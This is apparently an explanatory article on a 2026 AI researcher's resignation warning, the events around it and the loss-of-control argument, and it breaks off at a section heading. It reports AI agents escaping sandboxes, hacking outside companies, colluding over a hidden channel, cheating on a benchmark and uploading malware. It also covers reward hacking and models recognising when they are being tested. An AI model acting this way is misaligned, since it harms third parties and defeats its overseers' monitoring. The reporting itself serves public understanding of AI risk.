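# Jacob Coxon's September 2026 extinction warning, the call to slow AI, and Sam Altman's remarks a week later

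## What had happened at the AI companies before the warning?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A week later Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told a business conference in San Francisco that the world was "right to be afraid" and should trust AI companies. Much of the press reported this as his answer to Coxon. Both statements came at the end of a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers and OpenAI had paused part of its own training. Much of the argument that followed assumed knowledge of those events.

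### The two companies, and how a model is made

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was founded in 2015. In 2021 a group of its employees left, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety, and started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models of their time, known as frontier models. Both say they are careful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who worry about safety at the front of the field.

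That argument only works for a company that stays at the front, and staying there costs something. Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if they became more capable than it could control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had a stock-market listing ahead of it, with Anthropic and several Chinese companies competing hard, all of which gave it reasons to hurry, as reporters noted in The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?*

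AI labs train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, Coxon's field, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. Reinforcement learning (RL) runs come later. In an RL run, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Models get much of their skill at long practical jobs this way.

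A model can learn to score well without doing what the task was for. Researchers call this reward hacking. A standard example is an old program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled, repeatedly collecting the same bonus targets. Preventing this is part of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A severe enough alignment failure could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

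Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Many people in AI expect to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If that happens, there will be less time to find and fix alignment failures just as they become more dangerous, which is why so much of the debate is about speed.

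### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws by itself. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Many copies of the models ran as agents, each pursuing a task over a long series of steps. Each copy had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet.

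According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the agents got out, reached the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also took over part of an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company. Finally, they went back into OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

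No human had directed any of this. The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of its 898 exercises, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they had improvised a message board. Most of them already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how a solver arrived at the answer, and they kept trying for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

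Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical and stopped. Another recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to its own training. During one reinforcement learning run that fed into the main model, agents probed the systems around them more and more often, and the training rewarded them for it. This is a familiar kind of reward hacking, but these agents were skilled enough to do damage with it.

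In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", later calculated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

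Two models did this, though accounts differ on the number, and one did much more than the other. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. According to the August account, the unreleased research model drove the main break-in, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's analysis also found two OpenAI models and counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). OpenAI never meant to release the research model and has since locked it away. Astra, the company's next flagship model, had no part in the attack but caused OpenAI a separate problem a few weeks later.

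Anthropic, Coxon's employer, had a problem similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it said that it had reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Wu (2026) reported the disclosure for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *白宫为何召集美国人工智能企业开会* ("Why the White House called a meeting of US AI companies").

### "Pacing the Frontier"

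On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published a short public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) summarizes it as asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The employees were particularly concerned about automated development, in which AI systems build their successors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

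The "if" means that the signers asked for a way to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to use it. A researcher who thought the danger was decades away could sign in good conscience, and so could one who wanted everything stopped immediately. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer wanted a slowdown in the summer of 2026, let alone that they agreed with what Coxon wrote six weeks later.

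The signers went to the government even though they included people who run these companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone held back. A lab that slows down alone may hand its lead to a competitor, but a government might be able to bind all the labs at once, or at least those within its reach.

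Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy preserved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 on the first day, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and by 2 August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence. Others came from Google, Meta and smaller labs.

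### What governments did

White House officials met the AI companies on 4 August. The meeting originated in an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, which gave federal agencies until 1 August to work out a way of testing models for advanced hacking ability. The administration was already intervening in releases. In June it had blocked two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and it restored access several weeks later. News coverage tied the meeting to the break-ins. They made it more urgent and brought it most of its publicity, but they probably did not determine its date.

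The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no means of slowing any company down. A company with a sufficiently capable model could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and officials would test it against secret benchmarks. Wu explains that the order rules out reading any of this as a compulsory licence. Officials told the companies that they would test only closed models, leaving out those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The White House then declined to publish the framework, a decision one critic called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

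On the same day, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed "Pacing the Frontier." Citing the break-ins by both companies' models, he went further than its signers had and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

The states made blunter demands. On 4 August, Knowles (2026) reported in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had joined a 15-state demand that OpenAI preserve its records. The coalition also told OpenAI to stop the kind of test that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run such tests safely. On 24 August, Marshall issued a subpoena for documents, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He relied on consumer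 protection law, in particular Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. That law is an awkward fit for an attack on another company's servers, and his use of it suggests that few laws dealt with an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

### How long OpenAI paused, and why it started again

The word "pause" has been used for several halts at OpenAI that lasted different lengths of time. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed this work in stages. It also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks and was over by 18 August, when the company described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned RL run on hold while it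 trained and tested models on a smaller scale to gather evidence that they behaved as intended.

OpenAI ended the two-week pause because it judged that its safeguards had improved enough to meet a standard it had set itself. It had hardened its research systems, had them deliberately attacked to find weaknesses, and extended its automated monitoring to all RL training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

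OpenAI's reasons for pausing are less clear. One was that on 7 August it determined that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy in which it had promised to pause development at that point. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, but the company's statements about this are hard to reconcile. Altman had said in July that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. On 18 August the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later it listed the delay to its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its responses to the incident. Most likely, the break-in started the pause and Astra's test results prolonged or widened it.

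Either way, it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, took it as a good sign. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because somebody makes them, rather than delaying for a fixed period. The same report, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), also gave reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep this up, because the company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment work there had all recently left.

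In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after another of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It ended this later pause on 1 October. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it first had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes and fixed the flaws they found. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

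Despite the summer pause, OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. The company said the model came from its largest training run to date, which used more than 100,000 specialised AI chips. This was presumably not the RL run that was still on hold a week earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He closed the briefing with the words quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

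## What did Jacob Coxon say, and what did he leave unsaid?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher little known outside the industry, left Anthropic five days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers had quit frontier labs with public warnings, but many of the best known had worked on safety, while Coxon had worked on making the models more capable. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, an interview for TIME, took his departure as a sign that worry about the pace of AI had spread beyond the safety teams.

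### Coxon's career and his equity

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked for a while as a biostatistician, according to Goertzel (2026). *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* is a hostile account, but it calls him "the real thing technically". Goertzel, an AI researcher, gives more weight to a fellowship that Coxon held in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". On this view, Coxon already had his fears when he joined the labs. That may be right, but the evidence is thin, consisting of the fellowship and a scholarship whose exact size Goertzel calls "online gossip". Coxon's own account is consistent with it. He told TIME that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" the chance of the whole thing going wrong, which is how a person might talk about an argument they had known for years.

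Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work, he told the Wall Street Journal in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026). The article, published shortly before he posted anything himself, also reports that he is leaving the AI industry altogether.

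Accounts of how long Coxon stayed at Anthropic differ. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Another account says he started in July. Coxon himself said four months in Axios' *Scoop*, which fits the other facts best. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and he left two months short of that. If he had started in July, he would have been about four months short.

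Coxon offered the lost equity as proof of good faith, saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the suspicion, at least for Anthropic, that frightening talk about AI is a way of advertising it. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still stands to profit if talk of superhuman systems raises the value of AI companies, and to lose if a slowdown lowers it. His shares are therefore poor evidence about his motives either way, though leaving two months early did cost him something.

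### The seven posts

Coxon posted his thread on the evening of 8 September, California time. The Indian broadcaster NDTV printed nearly all of it. He began by saying that he had resigned after three years of pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", then wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Self-improving" here means recursive self-improvement, which he returned to repeatedly in interviews.

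In the second post, he said he expected the labs to soon build superhuman systems that could break into any computer, transform whole fields "overnight" and gain "real power and resources" for themselves. As evidence, he pointed to the progress everyone had already seen, which supports some of these predictions better than others. The summer's break-ins support the prediction about hacking. In mathematics, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which it said had taken about 10,000 agents 88 hours. TIME mentioned this example alongside Coxon's remarks. He had much less evidence that AI systems would gain power and resources, unless one counts the administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained over a research cluster in July.

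The third post supplied most of the headlines. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he thought many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while they "express fear privately". He ended with his own claim: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." He gave no argument for that ranking, and Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* pointed to other dangers, including a war in which one side has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

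He then compared his two employers. He said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that this is Anthropic's founding argument, repeated by someone who was leaving because of it. Coxon had presumably found it persuasive when he joined a few months earlier.

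The fifth post is about what people at the labs call the "endgame". According to Ramkumar, Coxon's colleagues had started using this word, along with "crunchtime", for the approach to self-improving models. Coxon called entering the endgame "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the office chat program. He also objected to any attempt to "speedrun" alignment, meaning to solve the alignment problem in a hurry while the race is on. He wrote that a company should need "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available" before trying this. Anthropic justifies staying at the front by assuming that the race will happen regardless, and Coxon wanted those who rely on that assumption to show that they had looked for an alternative.

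Coxon offered his only remedy in the sixth post. He wrote that he did not "feel like we're on track to prevent a global race" and that preventing one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In NDTV's paraphrase, he also took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the industry could in principle act together before a disaster. He was probably thinking of the response to the attack, when OpenAI paused some of its training and employees of rival labs signed a joint statement.

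Coxon ended with an appeal to researchers still at the labs. He asked whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He said they could carry on quietly because "it's happening anyway", or they could speak up now and "call for different conditions". He did not ask them to resign. What he told TIME about his former colleagues helps explain the appeal. He had discussed his decision with many of them and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried serious risks. He said they stayed because of an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which they had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

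These posts make three claims: that people who build AI believe it could cause human extinction, that OpenAI and Anthropic are behaving irresponsibly, and that development should slow down. Any of them could be true without the others. The people building AI might fear extinction and be mistaken. They might be right to fear it, and the labs might still be handling the danger as well as anyone could. A lab could also be reckless in ways that a slowdown would not fix.

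### What insiders believe

Coxon gave no probability of extinction. Someone who puts it at one in a hundred can honestly say that AI "could" kill everyone, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. Coxon also didn't name the executives he had in mind or estimate how many people shared the belief. His sentence reports what other people think, so it would remain true even if they were wrong.

Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed the thread as "doomer posting", he pointed to the chief executives' public statements. Altman and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

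The newer claim is that executives are more frightened in private than they let on, and outsiders can hardly check it. Coxon's testimony is firmer about Anthropic than about OpenAI. He told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while more frequent leaks at OpenAI discouraged candid talk and made it harder to tell what its executives really thought. He also said that many more people at OpenAI were there just for the money or had not thought about the stakes. So "the people building AI" cannot mean all of them, or even everyone he worked with. It probably means many senior people, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic, where he spent four months.

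In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon said that wherever one works in these companies, a conversation about the big risks comes up perhaps a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months than before. This hardly describes an office in constant fear, and he said there was not enough time to think about the risks constantly.

Coxon's own forecasts were mostly about people losing control of AI. He told Ramkumar that the world was on track for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He told TIME that AI escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people did something about it. These earlier dates are consistent with the end-of-decade date, since people could lose control of AI systems well before the systems killed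 anyone. He did not explain in the thread how losing control would lead to deaths.

He did not think the models of September 2026 were about to do any of this, and he told CNN that their danger to civilization lay in the future. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarized that interview as meaning there was no need to worry "yet". No single discovery had made him leave. He told TIME he had concluded that things were speeding up and that they were "not under control". He feared that if the pace of progress in mathematics carried over to AI research, each advance would speed up the next.

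### Whether the companies are acting irresponsibly

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct, although his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" sounds like such an accusation. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners at the time (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He also found its safety efforts earnest. Anyone who read only his first post would not expect these favorable comments.

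The two positions are consistent if the irresponsible act is taking part in the race at all. Coxon told Ramkumar that no company could responsibly develop AGI unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. By that standard, a frontier lab is irresponsible however carefully it works, so we can learn little from his verdict about how either company behaves day to day. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the similar point that he did not call the safety work fake but thought it inadequate given the pressure on it.

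He was blunter about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he told Axios, or "skip steps in the oversight process". This prediction is plausible, but he had no example from Anthropic to support it. He also thought the labs exaggerate the pressure. He said people sometimes showed what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the race comes from what each company believes about its rivals, and better information about what they are doing might ease it a little.

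The summer 2026 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, modestly supports his comparison. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C, but both received a D+ for existential safety. Gonzales notes that the index used evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the July break-in.

Coxon also raised a worry that would remain even if labs carried out every check they had promised. He told Axios that models can detect when someone is testing them, which was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Labs test a model to find out how it will act once people are using it. If the model can detect a test, its good behavior may show only that it behaves well in tests, and the lab could learn less than it thinks.

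Anthropic's own records show that the reverse mistake is also possible. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, the company published a longer assessment of the cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It had found a fourth case, from January 2026, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic had first said that the models appeared to think the real systems were part of the exercise. It now said that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed, because they had discounted or misread signs that they were on the real internet, and in some cases had continued despite the risk of harm.

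Gonzales reports that one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that 15 outside systems installed it. Gonzales also reports that the model's behavior hardly changed when Anthropic reran the situation with stronger hints that the internet was real, but that it mostly stopped when the researchers told it so outright. Something went badly wrong at a company that, by Coxon's account, was not cutting corners. The incident therefore supports his view of the whole industry more than it supports a charge against his employer.

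### How far he wanted to slow down

Coxon worded his most drastic proposal, a temporary ban on improving models, more cautiously than his others. He wrote that preventing a global race "may require" sacrifices and gave the ban as an example, but he did not say that governments should impose one. A reader could agree with him and still oppose a ban, either because a less drastic measure would be enough or because a ban would do too much harm. He left out who would impose the ban, how long it would last, which improvements it would cover and what would have to happen for it to end. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he had not told people what to do.

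Coxon filled in some of this in interviews, where he also asked for less. He told TIME that the leading companies should at minimum agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. A company could keep to such an agreement and still improve its models by other means. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start with similar restrictions between themselves, and that wider international agreements might follow. According to Gonzales, he also remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine, so a permanent halt would have meant giving up something he wanted.

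He did not insist on a ban afterwards either. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. Coxon told ABC News the next day that it was "great" and "a substantial step towards what I was talking about". That reaction shows what he wanted better than the most quoted words of the sixth post do. He seems to have wanted the companies to slow down together, and to have seen a ban as one way of achieving this that might be necessary.

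Coxon said he "definitely" regretted his work on the technology, though he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He had not settled on what to do next. He admired *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go, and its publisher, the AI Futures Project, and hoped to do something similar. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that if the worst did not happen, he might work for "an auditing agency" or some other outside body that monitors the companies.

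### What the reports got wrong

Several news organisations misreported what Coxon had said or who he was. ABC News called him a former safety researcher, but his field was pretraining. Three years in pretraining would give him a good sense of how fast models improve, but his colleagues who work on alignment are better placed to judge whether alignment research can keep up.

NDTV said in its opening sentence that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, probably because it misread his wording. He wrote that he had spent "the last three years" at both companies, meaning three years in total. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, stayed close to that phrase and kept its ambiguity. Coxon spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI, so his description of Anthropic is based on a much shorter time there.

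The phrase "kill all humans" comes from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, not from Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of that happening above 10% "within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) attributes his words to "insiders" in its headline but quotes each man correctly in the text. Coxon gave no probability, although retellings that merge the two men's statements say he did.

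The dates were also muddled. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, or about 2030. He never mentioned 2036, which comes from adding ten years to the date of Hubinger's reply. Conversely, the summary that paddo attached to his post applied Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", which made the forecast considerably more alarming than it was. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (2026) gave the right year, writing of extinction "by 2030", but its headline turned a belief that Coxon attributed to others into his own warning.

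The Straits Times' headline *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) contains a smaller mistake, putting "playing" in quotation marks where Coxon wrote "gambling". People who play with lives may simply not care about them, but a gambler hopes to win something, and Coxon thought the people at Anthropic knew what they were staking.

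## How could AI kill everyone within a few years, on this argument?

Coxon predicted that people could lose control of AI but did not explain how that would kill anyone. When he and two colleagues went public, Axios told its readers that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". That is fair to the posts, but other researchers have spelled out the reasoning behind them, and it is possible to appraise that step by step:

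1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Their abilities then grow faster than people can check them.
3. The resulting system has aims that nobody intended.
4. It can gain resources and resist correction.
5. It has the means and a reason to act against people.

Each step assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. At 50% per step, that falls to about 3%. Someone could call each step plausible whether they gave it 80% or 50%. The chain leaves out the separate danger of people deliberately using AI to kill.

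### AI systems take over AI research

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model with a ten-hour horizon may therefore finish a ten-hour task in minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work.

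On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

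If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from November's 27 hours, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) after 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, in September 2027. It would reach a working year (2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

These dates are fairly robust to measurement errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large is little more than one doubling, so it would shift both dates by only about four months.

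A bigger problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon is now well past that easy stretch, but there could be other easy or hard stretches between 27 hours and 2,000, and we can't locate them from past results.

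Even if the trend held, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed half the time at checkable tasks that take a skilled person a year. That would fall short of superintelligence, which would also have to excel in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer. Reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. METR included some tasks of this kind, and models did worse than people at one that involved scoring philosophical arguments. The calculation above extrapolates one trend on one kind of task, and it does not forecast superintelligence or the end of human involvement in research.

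A more direct test is to look inside a lab. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data and staff, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

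This was faster than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when AI makes capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate people had sustained without much help from AI. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the filing and concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

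Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. If better algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computers to run experiments on. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the supply of computers is fixed, labor has to grow by the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup in algorithms takes four to nine times the labor. Because researchers also use up the easy ideas first, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labor, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes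 that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other labs have reported less dramatic results. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved even where the company was automating parts of the work.

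Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection, based on data OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. Naam compared the length of task that models completed 80% of the time in that research with the length predicted from METR's chart. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's figures imply that the real 80% horizons were about ten minutes. This is a serious challenge to reading "27 hours" as a description of office work.

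The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. It converts scores on a general index of benchmarks into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements directly. Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of the other two. Some real tasks may be impossible, and if more than one in five are, no system can succeed at 80% of them. Short horizons also do not rule out a large speedup, since a model that fails at most long, messy jobs can still save researchers a lot of time on short ones. AI is probably speeding up AI research a lot at one lab at least, but nobody has yet shown that the research would carry on without people.

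### Abilities outrun the checks

METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, made early in the year, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore could not tell whether the model could handle less than a day's work or more than a week's. It had too few long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take.

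Forecasting from such data is hard even for specialists. In January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. METR was using different tasks by then, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but her original guess looks fairly accurate.

The labs' own assessments have lagged too. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered automated AI research and relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and said the argument left out the possibility of a substantial speedup before AI research was fully automated. Six months later METR estimated that such a speedup was under way at Anthropic.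 The investigation behind that estimate took a few months, which at the current rate is about one doubling of the time horizon.

AI can also help with the checking, as OpenAI's automated monitoring already does, but monitoring for known kinds of misbehavior is easier than working out what to test for. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If AI gets better at producing capable models sooner than at evaluating them, automation will widen the gap between the two.

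Another reason for hope is that unreliable AI makes a poor researcher. An agent that games its grading will also fake experimental results, and a lab that builds on those results will waste its time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and they discussed whether misalignment would itself slow recursive self-improvement. It probably would to some extent. It would also give labs a strong commercial reason to fix misbehavior that hinders research, but much less reason to fix the rest.

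### The system has aims that nobody intended

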